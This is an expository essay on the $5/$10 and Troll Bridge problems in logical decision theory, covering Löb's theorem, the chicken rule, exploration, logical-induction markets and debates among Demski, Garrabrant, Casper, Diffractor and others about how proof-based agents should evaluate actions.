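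Demski's argument supposes that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses anyway. The agent must then have found a proof that crossing yields 10, so PA proves that the agent won't cross. Demski reasons that an action looks very attractive when PA proves that the agent won't take it, so PA can also predict that the agent will cross, unless wading looks equally attractive. For wading to look that attractive, there would have to be a proof that it yields 10. PA would then prove that the agent won't wade either, so PA would be inconsistent.

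The mistake is in the requirement about wading, and it appears at level 1 of the table for the agent that checks wading first. At that level, PA proves that it proves that wading yields 10, so □□(W → U() = 10) holds. But □(W → U() = 10) doesn't hold, because the agent waded at level 0 and got 0. PA therefore doesn't refute wading and remains consistent, and the bridge is safe. If the agent checks crossing first, a tie with wading can't stop it from crossing, so the argument doesn't need this step.

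### Fitting the troll to the agent

Demski's other answer to Armstrong was a troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by default. The agent that checks wading first still crosses safely, because it never reaches its default and so the troll behaves exactly like the original one.

Demski's troll makes a difference only to an agent that reaches its default. We can construct such an agent from the one that checks crossing first if we remove its search for a proof that wading yields 0 and make crossing the default. With the original troll, this agent crosses at level 0 and dies, wades at level 1, and crosses safely at every higher level. PA then proves neither that crossing yields 10 nor that it yields −10. Demski thought a sensible agent should have this uncertainty, so Armstrong's objection succeeds here.

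With Demski's troll, the bridge also blows up at every level from 2 on. PA now proves that crossing yields −10, as Demski expected. But the agent never searches for that proof, so it crosses by default and gets −10.

A different troll stops the agent that checks wading first. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that the agent won't cross. This also seems like a dumb reason to cross, at least to someone who trusts proofs in PA.

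| Level | First sentence on the agent's list that PA proves | Does PA prove that the agent won't cross? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wading yields 10 | Yes | Wade | 0 |
| 1 | Crossing yields 10 | Yes | Cross | −10 |
| 2 and above | Wading yields 0 | No | Wade | 0 |

At level 1, PA proves both that the agent won't cross and that crossing yields 10, because the agent waded at the only lower level. The agent crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge. At every higher level, PA no longer proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent wades. Since the agent crosses only at level 1, PA proves that crossing yields −10. Crossing now indicates that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, rather than that PA is inconsistent.

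The new troll also stops the agent that checks crossing first, whose table is the same as with the original troll, so reordering the checks doesn't help. A program that always crosses still gets 10, because PA could prove that the program won't cross only if PA were inconsistent.

I think Armstrong was right that the original proof depends on the agent's code, and Demski was right that changing the code may not avoid the problem. But the troll that works against both orders is different from the one Demski proposed, and the tables don't show that every proof-based agent has a troll that can stop it.

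### What the agent learns about an action it doesn't take

In these problems, the agent has two possible actions. It takes its actual action at every level from some point on, so the other action can occur only at finitely many lower levels. At each of those levels, PA is inconsistent or becomes inconsistent after we add finitely many iterated consistency claims. PA proves "if the agent takes the other action, the utility is u" exactly when the utility is u at every level where the agent takes that action. The conditional therefore describes what the other action yields when PA fails in one of these ways.

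Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $10 at no level, so PA proves every conditional that begins "if the agent takes the $10". The chicken rule ensures that each action occurs at some level, but that level may not resemble the real situation. This doesn't matter in the $5/$10 problem, because taking the $5 yields 5 at every level. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing yields −10 at some levels and 10 at others, and the agent might cross only at levels where crossing yields −10.

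Giving the agent a stronger theory only moves the problem to higher levels. PA+1 proves a sentence if it holds at level 1 and above, so an agent that uses PA+1 can ignore the fatal crossing at level 0. But if the troll watches for an inconsistency in PA+1 instead, it also blows up the bridge at level 1, and the agent that checks crossing first wades from level 2 on. Each further consistency axiom lets the agent ignore another level, but the troll can then watch for an inconsistency in the stronger theory.

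Barasz and colleagues found a similar limit in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each number K, they define a program, WaitFairBot, that defects at every level up to K, just as DefectBot does, and considers cooperating only above K. If K is large enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will therefore also defect at level K. WaitFairBot then never finds the proof of cooperation it needs, so the two programs do not achieve mutual cooperation.

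## What changes when the agent has probabilities and can explore

The agents so far act only on what they can prove, so they can't weigh a small risk against a large gain. Both problems still arise for agents with probabilities, and the agent's refusal to cross the bridge becomes harder to defend. People often suggest that uncertainty would solve the problems, on the grounds that an agent that isn't sure what it will do has nothing to base a spurious proof on, and that an agent that thinks the bridge is probably safe should cross.

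### Dividing by zero

The trouble for EDT comes from the formula by which it rates an action. For each outcome, the agent calculates

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action),

multiplies the result by the outcome's utility, and adds up the products. Suppose an agent facing the two bills is certain that it will take the $5. Then P(take $10) is 0. P(get $10 and take $10) can't be higher, so it is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Probability theory therefore leaves the value of the $10 completely open, much as PA proves every conditional about an action that it refutes.

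We could define 0/0 by convention, but a bad convention would be self-confirming. If an agent is certain that it will leave the $10 and counts 0/0 as a utility of 0, it takes the $5, which makes its belief correct.

In standard Bayesian theory, this certainty is hard to avoid. The theory assumes logical omniscience, so the agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. The output of a deterministic program is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its own code should know its action before it chooses. Demski and Garrabrant add that dropping the assumption doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with limited logical knowledge may still work out what it will do.

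### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

A real agent might know its source code perfectly and still be unsure about the hardware that runs it. Every action then has some positive probability, so the agent can always divide by that probability when it conditions on the action. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5/$10 problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

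For example, suppose the agent is 95% sure that it really faces the problem, whichever bill it takes, and that utilities range from 0 to 10. Suppose it has also proved that, if it really faces the problem, taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. The $10 is then worth at most 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and the $5 is worth at least 0.95 × 5, or 4.75. The agent therefore takes the $5, which makes the sentence about the $10 true. So a proof of that sentence would still make it true, as Löb's theorem requires.

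Uncertainty can also give the agent an estimate that is well defined but absurd. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits and makes it go right. The damage would also have many other bad effects. If the chance of this is one in a billion, then P(right) is one in a billion, and all of that probability comes from cases in which the agent is damaged. The agent therefore concludes that going right would be a disaster, however pleasant the right path is. If it goes left only because of this conclusion, it is making a mistake that it can never discover from the calculation.

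Even without cosmic rays, estimates of P(outcome | action) get worse as the action becomes less likely. *musings on exploration* points out that dividing by a small P(action) magnifies any error in P(outcome and action). If the action has probability 1/1000, an error of 1/1000 in P(outcome and action) is enough to change the conditional probability from 0 to 1.

### Learning by trying the other action

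The agent could instead use epsilon-exploration, which means acting at random with some small probability ε and otherwise taking the action that looks best. If it plays the $5/$10 game often enough, it will sometimes take the $10 and learn that it receives $10. Demski's 2017 post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* treats the problem as solved for agents that explore this way, because a false belief that the $10 is harmful can't make them avoid it forever.

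Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent could tell it wasn't about to explore, it could again be certain of its action, and the spurious conditionals would return. They add that it could also learn to treat exploration as a special case, and conclude that the $10 pays well when taken at random but not when taken on purpose. They suggest having the agent explore by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of which one it will take. The agent then can't foresee an exploration step, because foreseeing it would change what the agent is sure of.

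Exploration can also be dangerous. *musings on exploration* lists some actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that keeps exploring in a world with inescapable traps will eventually fall into one. According to the post, an agent can be expected to delete its exploration step for this reason, and ideally it would experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. But such an agent may never try the action it is wrong about. The post cites an example by Leike and Hutter in which an agent starts out nearly convinced that it will go to hell unless it performs a particular series of actions, so it performs them forever and never learns whether it was right.

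A reader of the post thought the danger was smaller than it seems, because an agent could learn mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents. For example, it could simulate a slightly simpler agent choosing between the two bills and see what each choice brings. Few agents would have to take the risk themselves. The post's author replied that in the standard version, each agent still explores forever.

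### When exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent, in a world of similar agents, that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft during an exploration step may go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. If the agent learns from this that stealing has good results and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see the policy in the code and won't hire the agent.

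*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the $5/$10 problem in which the agent gets a large additional reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. If the reward is worth $100 and the agent almost always takes the $5, it usually gets $105. When it explores by taking the $10, the predictor still expects it to take the $5, so the agent gets $110. The agent learns that taking the $10 is better and switches to it. The predictor then expects it to take the $10, so the agent gets only $10. The agent's observations were accurate, but they didn't show what it would get if it usually took the $10.

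In the plain $5/$10 problem, the payoffs don't depend on predictions about the agent, so exploration teaches it the right values. In Troll Bridge, the troll knows why the agent crosses and responds to that reason, so exploration can teach the agent the wrong value for crossing.

### A bridge for an agent that can take risks

*Troll Bridge* gives a version of the problem for an agent that uses probabilities. The agent's beliefs "respect logic", which here means it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes.

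```
A():  if P(A() = cross) = 0, cross
      if P(A() = wade) = 0, wade
      otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility,
          or wade if they are equal

U():  if the agent crosses because of its first line, the utility is −10
      if it crosses for any other reason, it is 10
      if it wades, it is 0
```

The agent's first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. They keep the agent from dividing by zero, because it calculates expected utilities only if both actions have positive probability. The troll considers it dumb for the agent to cross only because it was certain that it wouldn't.

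Let D again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves D, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, either P(cross) was 0 or crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. If P(cross) was positive, crossing had an expected utility of −10, because PA proves D and the agent's beliefs respect logic. Wading had an expected utility of 0, so crossing wasn't the better action.
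4. So P(cross) was 0, and the agent crossed because of its first line.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. We have shown that if PA proves D, then D is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

The agent is then certain that crossing yields −10, and it wades.

Unlike the proof for the purely logical bridge, this one doesn't depend on the order in which the agent checks its actions, so swapping the first two lines doesn't help the agent. If P(cross) is 0 exactly when PA refutes crossing, this troll behaves the same as the one in the tables above that stops the proof-based agent in both orders. Having the agent wade in a tie makes the proof simpler but isn't essential. If the agent crosses in a tie instead, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof works in the same way.

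### The size of the risk makes no difference

Let q be the probability that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses. The expected utility of crossing is 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, which is more than 0 if q is below 1/2. An agent that thinks its logic is very probably sound should therefore cross.

If an explosion lowers the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the expected utility of crossing is 10(1 − q) − 0.000001q, which is positive as long as q is below about 0.9999999. The agent should therefore cross even if it is almost certain of an explosion. But it wades in both cases, because it has proved that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so its q is exactly 1.

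The agent may still think it extremely unlikely that its first line will ever apply, with a chance of, say, one in a million. By D, it crosses only if that line applies, so P(cross) is at most one in a million, and all of that probability comes from cases in which the troll blows up the bridge. The cosmic-ray example has the same structure, with damaged circuits in place of unsound logic. In both, the agent judges an action by what happens when a rare malfunction makes it take that action. Because it judges the action this way, it would never take it without the malfunction.

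Demski therefore regards the probabilistic agent's refusal to cross as an outright mistake. The agent should give some probability to having crossed for a good reason and weigh that against the probability of having crossed for a bad one.

### Agents that don't know all of logic

A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent with reasonable doubts about logic would cross because its expected utility was positive, and that this reason doesn't reveal any inconsistency. Surviving would also give the agent some useful evidence that it was consistent. Demski answered that if an uncertain agent finds the Löbian proof, it still becomes certain of the conclusion, and its doubts no longer matter. The argument therefore requires only that the agent believe the proofs it sees and eventually see this one, not that it know every logical truth.

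The reader later raised a better objection. If □D means that PA proves D, the agent might not have found the proof yet, and might cross because crossing still looks good. Step 3 then fails. If □D instead means that the agent's own search can find a proof, step 3 works, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski agreed that the argument needs the second meaning, together with Critch's bounded version of the theorem. He conceded that this complicates the details, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. The result for a particular limited agent therefore depends on what its search can find.

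### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Since the bridge would hold if the agent crossed for a good reason, it is tempting to make the agent cross occasionally and let it learn from the results. Demski argues that this is another version of the chicken rule. He connects the two with a series of rules:

- If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes the action.
- If the agent gives an action probability 0, it takes the action.
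- If the agent gives an action a probability below ε, it takes the action.
- The agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules are the same for an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly those sentences that its logic refutes. The second rule covers actions the agent is sure it won't take. The third also covers actions it is nearly sure it won't take, for which it has little experience and so poor estimates. The fourth differs from the third only in getting its randomness from an outside source, such as a coin, instead of from the agent's own probabilities. All four rules keep every action possible, so that the agent has something to base its estimates on.

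The troll can therefore treat exploration as a dumb reason to cross. In this version, the game repeats and the agent learns from each round. With a small probability, it explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it follows the two probability checks and then takes the action with the higher expected utility, breaking ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

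Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 in some round, but crosses anyway. It knew that wading yields 0, so crossing can't have looked better. It must have been exploring, or P(cross) must have been 0. But exploration gives crossing a positive probability, so P(cross) could have been 0 only if PA was inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing yields −10. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the agent can prove this.

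From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time. Its experience matches its theory, so further exploration cannot correct the theory.

### Whether punishing exploration is fair

*musings on exploration* considers this version of the bridge unfair. It sets the payoffs at 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying put and 0 for an explosion. The post argues that one can design a similar troll for almost any method of learning by trial and error. The troll can watch for random exploration, or, if the method adds a bonus to actions that would provide useful information, blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. It could even look for people who think "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". Because experiments are among the best ways to learn what causes what, the post argues that we shouldn't expect any agent to do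 well in a world that punishes experimenting.

The post allowed one exception, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a theory of the world at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each theory is, and acts as if that theory were true. A commenter objected that a troll could punish this randomness too. The author agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though crossing isn't its highest-ranked action.

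This criticism succeeds against a troll that only makes it harder to learn. *Troll Bridge* makes the same distinction with an ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to prefer and doesn't reason about proofs. Suppose the program explores in 2% of rounds, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to cross. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses safely in 98% of rounds and gets blown up in another 1%. Its average reward for crossing is about 9.8, so it keeps crossing. If it starts out expecting crossing to be bad, it crosses only when it explores and gets −10 each time, so it continues to expect crossing to be bad.

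The second learner is unlucky, but it draws a sensible conclusion from what it has seen. Its failure also depends on its initial expectations, so by Demski's first test this isn't a genuine Troll Bridge problem. In the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he adds that a very capable learner would probably develop some form of internal logical reasoning. One could then ask how that reasoning gets it across the bridge, even though the learning algorithm itself doesn't have the Troll Bridge problem.

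### A learner that crosses for a long time and then stops

The exploring agent is still a Bayesian that updates on proofs, which Demski doesn't consider a good way to handle uncertainty about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a better method, an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as that of PA and refines these probabilities over time. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. The market learns patterns long before it has proofs. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to calculate, it eventually gives each possible value of a late digit a probability of about 10%.

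*Troll Bridge* claims that an exploring agent with such a market can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round and seeming to have learned that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. The post omits the argument, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* contains a sketch of it. Demski attributes the sketch mainly to Eisenstat and says he hasn't checked it in detail.

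Suppose the market has received a proof by round n that crossing in that round leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses anyway. If n is large enough, the market's prices nearly agree with the proofs it has received, so crossing can't have looked better than staying. The agent must therefore have been exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge. So for large n, if there is such a proof, crossing does lead to an explosion, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. When the agent finds it, it stops crossing except to explore.

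Paul Christiano doubted the sketch. He wanted more care with "large enough" and suggested testing it on a market in which one trader starts with 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, this trader will lose its influence immediately when there is a proof that crossing is bad. He was less sure about markets whose prices move quickly toward what has been proved but don't jump there.

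*Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 post by a forum user called Diffractor, follows up Christiano's suggestion and concludes that a market whose prices jump to 100% probably does make the agent stop crossing. The original design of Garrabrant and colleagues seems to allow the same failure. That design limits how much each trader can lose, but once a sentence has a proof, a trader that buys shares in it can't lose, and so can buy as many as it likes. Even a poor trader can then outbid the rich one. A proof thus controls the price, and the price controls the action, as a Löbian argument requires. Diffractor suspects that the same loophole could bring back the $5/$10 problem, with the order in which proofs arrive determining which bill the agent comes to prefer.

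Diffractor also describes a modified market that limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. It includes a rich trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and would spend everything it has to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents. Since staying put is worth 0.5, the agent crosses. Traders who bet against the rich trader sell shares for about 50 cents each, and those shares usually turn out to be worth a dollar, so these traders should gradually go broke.

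The argument assumes that information about safe crossings doesn't arrive later than information about explosions. It also assumes that a gambler playing a losing game against a much richer opponent will almost never catch up, which Diffractor considers very likely but didn't prove. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, though Diffractor says it keeps all the useful properties proved in the original paper. The claim that learners of this type must eventually stop crossing therefore rests on an unchecked sketch, and may depend on how the market treats a new proof.

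### Stopping before the proof

Another reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that an agent could protect itself by not thinking too hard. If it noticed its reasoning heading toward the Löbian proof, it could stop, or return to its earlier beliefs and think about something else. Demski doubted that an agent could do this reliably. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are least reliable. If it returns to its earlier beliefs without remembering why, it will repeat the same reasoning, and if it does remember, its beliefs aren't really the earlier ones.

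*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* examines a more careful version of this idea. The agent runs its market for a short time, then uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the beliefs it will have after running the market longer. This helps with several problems in which an agent does worse because it knows too much. But to choose good policies, the agent has to make the first run longer from round to round, and Demski argues that however slowly that run grows, it will eventually include the Löbian proof.

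### Tying beliefs to proofs less tightly

Diffractor's agent can cross because it doesn't fully believe everything it sees proved. If a proof appeared that the bridge would blow up, the limit on purchases would keep the price from adjusting to the proof, and the agent would cross anyway. So a proof that the bridge would blow up doesn't imply that it would, and the Löbian proof never appears.

Readers have proposed a simpler way to get the same effect. Because an agent is fallible, perhaps it should treat a proof that it will take an action as making that action only 99.9% likely. This can block the argument in the $5/$10 problem at the step from "PA proves that I take the $5" to "I take the $5", because the second sentence no longer follows with certainty. But if the remaining 0.1% is only the chance of a hardware fault, the agent may still be able to carry out the argument for the case in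 which its hardware works, as in the 95% example. The agent has to be less than certain of what it has proved even in that case.

Löb's theorem fails if □X means "X has a probability of at least 0.95", which a comment under *musings on exploration* credits Eisenstat with noticing. The proof of the theorem repeatedly goes from □(X → Y) and □X to □Y. If X → Y and X each have a probability of 0.95, Y may have a probability of only 0.90, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't fix this, because one such step guarantees a probability of only 0.998.

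In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts that this kind of looseness can block the proof at the bridge, but objects that no principle supports it. An agent that gives a proven sentence a probability of 99.9% will sell for 99.9 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Anyone who knows the proof can buy the ticket and make a tenth of a cent without risk. By the usual standards for beliefs, the agent should therefore follow its proofs more closely, and those standards set no point at which it should stop. But if it improves its beliefs this way, it starts refusing to cross the bridge and loses far more than it was losing on such bets.

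Demski still thinks the approach is worth pursuing, especially if someone finds a reason why beliefs should be only loosely tied to proofs in exactly this case. He himself proposes keeping beliefs fully tied to proofs and loosening the agent's counterfactuals instead.

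## Why the two examples are told together

An agent that can read its own code may find a proof of what it is about to do. If it always acts in line with such proofs, it can end up taking the $5 in the $5/$10 problem because it has proved that it will. If it is ready to act against them, it takes the $10, but it may refuse to cross a safe bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. Someone who knows only one of the examples could easily think that switching to the other policy solves the problem.

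### Obeying a proof or defying it

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of decision problems in which even a very capable system might choose badly, presents the choice in this form. It imagines an agent that reasons in a system at least as strong as PA and encounters a proof in that system that it will take a certain action. Spurious proofs can mislead the agent if its policy is to obey such proofs, and it faces the Troll Bridge problem if its policy is to defy them. Casper explained the choice again in a 2022 post for beginners about Rob, a robot who obeys every proof about his own actions.

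A reader of that post objected that Rob has no such choice. If the proof is valid, he will take the action whatever his policy is, and if it is flawed, it proves nothing. Another reader answered that Rob's policy matters even if nobody ever shows him a proof, because the argument from Löb's theorem depends on what he would do if shown one. If his code makes him obey the proof, PA can prove that a proof of the action would lead to the action, and by Löb's theorem such a proof then exists. If his code makes him do something else, the argument lacks its premise.

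A simple obeying agent shows how little the action's value matters:

```
A():  for each action a:
          if PA proves "A() = a", return a
      otherwise, take the action with the highest proven utility
```

Let b be the action the agent checks first. If PA proves "A() = b", the agent returns b. PA can prove this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A() = b", and the agent takes b. It never reaches the line about utilities, so it takes the $10 only if it happens to check the $10 first, and otherwise it takes the $5.

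The same argument doesn't work for the second action on the list. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent takes each action, and the agent would stop at the first. PA therefore can't establish that a proof of the second action would lead the agent to take it. Casper argues similarly in a footnote that an agent that knows its actions exclude each other can't commit itself to obeying a second proof after the first, so no contradiction arises.

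Casper also assumes that the defying agent judges an action by what follows logically from taking it, which he calls an inferential theory of counterfactuals. Without this assumption, an agent could defy proofs and still cross the bridge, for example by holding its beliefs about its own logic fixed while it imagined crossing. Casper's choice between two pitfalls therefore applies only to agents that use logical consequence to evaluate their actions.

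By the level method from provability logic, either PA proves that a proof-based agent won't cross, or the agent crosses at some level. At the lowest level where it crosses, PA proves that it won't, because it doesn't cross at any level below. The agent therefore crosses despite a proof that it won't. If a troll blows up the bridge in exactly this case, then for any agent that crosses at some level, PA can't prove that crossing is safe. So an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 doesn't cross this bridge, whatever order it checks its actions in.

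Demski's version of the dilemma in *Troll Bridge* is a catch-22 about the chicken rule. An agent needs the rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule can lead to another harmful Löbian proof at the bridge. All the agents he shows failing there use some version of the rule. Demski thinks dropping the rule would be too severe a response, because it would let back in the spurious proofs, which he considers much more common. Something else would then have to exclude them, perhaps a full account of counterlogicals (conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible), and variants of the bridge cause trouble for some of the candidates. Another possible conclusion is that the bridge is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

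Demski and Casper describe different aspects of the same difficulty. The chicken rule ensures that PA doesn't refute crossing, and the inferential theory makes the agent evaluate crossing by the strange circumstances in which it would cross. A repair could change either the rule or the theory.

### What each example can test

Nobody disputes that the agent should take the $10, and the $5/$10 problem contains no predictor or copy of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to separate two tasks. In the $5/$10 problem, the agent has to identify one part of the world as itself, so that it can treat the rest as depending on what that part does. In problems like Newcomb's, it also has to work out what to do about other parts of the world that resemble it.

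The first task seems trivial to us because we do it when we set up the problem. We describe the bills, leave a gap for an agent, and try different programs in the gap. An agent inside the world can't observe such a gap. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider whether correct counterfactuals might be only a product of how people write down decision problems. They answer that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions and we still don't know what.

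The $5/$10 problem is so simple that many repairs solve it. The chicken rule, a search that tries the highest utility first, a search that tries short proofs first, and random exploration all lead the agent to take the $10 in the basic version. In the Troll Bridge problem, unlike the $5/$10 problem, the payoff depends on why the agent acts, so a mistaken picture of its own reasons can change its choice. An agent that passes the $5/$10 problem can therefore still fail at the bridge.

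The Troll Bridge problem is weaker evidence in some ways because it needs a troll that can inspect the agent's reasons, and people disagree about whether such a troll is fair. Someone who knew only this problem could object that the agent is right not to cross, or that nobody will ever meet such a troll. In the $5/$10 problem, a similar proof leads the agent to a bad choice without a troll. That problem might seem fixable with one extra line of code, but Troll Bridge shows what can go wrong with that line.

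In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski treats both examples as evidence that an agent shouldn't expect an action to lead to whatever it logically entails. The evidence from the $5/$10 problem is hard to dispute but leaves many alternatives open. The Troll Bridge problem rules out more of them, but only for people who accept that the agent should cross.

A reply under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* also describes the $5/$10 problem as a test for decision algorithms. The test may reveal a fault in an algorithm, or only in someone's informal idea of how the algorithm works. An algorithm won't necessarily fail, and one usually has to change it before the test applies. The tester has then broken the algorithm on purpose, which may still be instructive. This is a reasonable defence of Demski and Garrabrant's agent, with its convenient default, and of trolls designed to fit a particular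 theory.

### Readers who see no problem

One reader of Casper's 2022 post said that the many explanations they had seen using the $5/$10 problem and the Troll Bridge problem had all "bounced off my brain". As the reader understood it, counterfactual reasoning fails in formal systems because a false premise implies anything. The reader asked why anyone should care, since Gödel had already shown that such systems are incomplete.

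The agent in the $5/$10 problem takes the $5 because of how it responds to proofs. Material implication is only part of the explanation, since the repaired agent also uses it and takes the $10.

The repaired agent doesn't cross the bridge, but PA doesn't prove this, so it can't derive every conclusion from the supposition that the agent crosses. PA proves that crossing yields −10 but not that crossing yields 10.

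A similar fault occurs in agents that don't choose by proof. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets its expectations from a market of traders, as in logical induction. Suppose a very rich trader bets accurately on what the agent's usual action will bring and bets that the alternative would be worse. The agent acts on the market's expectations and avoids the alternative. The bets about the alternative are settled only if the agent takes it, so the trader loses nothing on them and can repeat them in the next round. The post treats the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents as another case of this problem.

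In the $5/$10 problem, PA proves everything the agent needs, including that the $10 bill yields $10. The agent fails because PA also proves a spurious conditional. Attributing the failure to Gödel's incompleteness, which means that some truths have no proof, is therefore almost backwards. Incompleteness even helps the repaired agent with the oracle, because PA cannot prove what that agent will do and so does not prove the spurious conditionals.

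Incompleteness matters more in the Troll Bridge problem, but by itself it would only leave the agent unsure about crossing, not certain that the bridge would explode. Casper replied to the reader that the problems have less to do with incompleteness than with ways someone could manipulate an agent.

The objection that an agent like Rob must have an inconsistent logic fails for the $5/$10 problem, where he has to trust his proofs about only one sentence. The objection was stronger against Casper's first sketch of the bridge argument, which seemed to assume that Rob could rely on his own consistency. The argument doesn't need that assumption, so Casper rewrote the passage.

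Rob obeys any proof that he will take the action, so a statement about how he responds to a proof only has to include the condition that some such proof exists, which □ expresses. One critic also thought the statement would have to contain the proof itself, which would be true if Rob responded to only one particular text.

Another comment called it "just silly" to treat cause and effect in the world as logical implication, which is close to Eisenstat's diagnosis of the Troll Bridge problem. A reader of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* made a milder version of the complaint, arguing that the $5/$10 problem arises only because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals so that they can keep using proof systems. The reader was impressed by how far this approach gets them but thought nobody should be surprised that it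 has limits, and therefore expected that it wouldn't be hard to invent a formal system that avoids the problem.

This seems right about the $5/$10 problem alone, which several simple changes avoid. It is less convincing as a reason to lose interest. Researchers used logical implication because it lets an agent find itself and its copies in the world without a causal graph. A replacement would have to do the same and also handle the Troll Bridge problem. Demski and Garrabrant add that people take the $10 without difficulty, while attempts to write down a formal reasoner keep running into this kind of trouble. They infer that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand.

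### Whether the examples matter in practice

Demski doesn't expect many real troll bridges. When asked under his post, he wrote that he made "no claim that this sort of case is common", and that a scenario in which it threatened humanity might require alien superintelligences to troll a human-built AI, which wasn't high on his list of concerns. He uses outlandish examples because simple cases show more clearly how a theory of counterfactuals works, while its recommendations in complicated real situations are hard to work out. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he still calls the problem "real and concerning" for EDT. The concern is whether EDT is the right theory, and that doesn't depend on how often such cases occur.

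Demski and Garrabrant say much the same about the $5/$10 problem. They discuss agents that know their own actions because the example shows that we are confused about the consequences of actions even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum, not because they fear that future machines will have trouble with such knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper, they compare their approach to that of a computer scientist whose abstract model no one could run. A programmer who complains about this misses the model's purpose, which is to explain something that also matters for programs people do run.

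MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the *Embedded Agency* series, warns against linking each puzzle directly to a specific AI failure, and it doesn't assume that future AI systems will be "written in second-order logic". The worry is that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that developers may build powerful systems while still using them. The post concedes that evolution produced human brains without any such understanding. A capable agent can therefore be built without solving the puzzles, and their practical value depends on how much a better understanding of agency would help people predict and trust what they build.

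Casper claims that an adversary could exploit an agent that has either weakness but otherwise behaves normally. This would require someone to build an agent that follows proofs about its own actions or evaluates actions by logical consequence. Casper also doubts that such a weakness would be stable.

The two examples seem to have rarely been used together in 2025 and 2026. LessWrong's entry on the $5/$10 problem, last edited in March 2026, gives the two informal versions and doesn't mention Troll Bridge. Löb's theorem remains in use, mostly in work on programs that cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to invite mathematicians into the field, introduces the theorem through FairBot and uses neither example in its section on logic and game theory.

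Levine asks how much longer the proof of the theorem's conclusion can be than the proof of its premise, and lists this as an open problem. An answer would help show how long two programs must search before they cooperate and how long Demski and Garrabrant's agent must search before it takes the $5, since both search times depend on the length of a Löbian proof.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the bounded form of the theorem to two copies of a program like Critch's, which cooperate once their search limit is large enough. Like Rob, these programs act on a proof about what they will do, but here the result is good for both.

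The obeying agent's fault more closely resembles the "self-endorsement hazard" in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025), which discusses policies for accepting claims, such as the claim that an AI model is safe. The hazard is that, by Löb's theorem, a policy accepts a claim whenever it can establish that the claim would be correct if the policy accepted it. For an ordinary claim about a model's safety, though, the policy could hardly establish this without first proving that the model is safe. The hazard is more serious when accepting a claim helps to make it true, as when Rob accepts a proof that he will take the $5.

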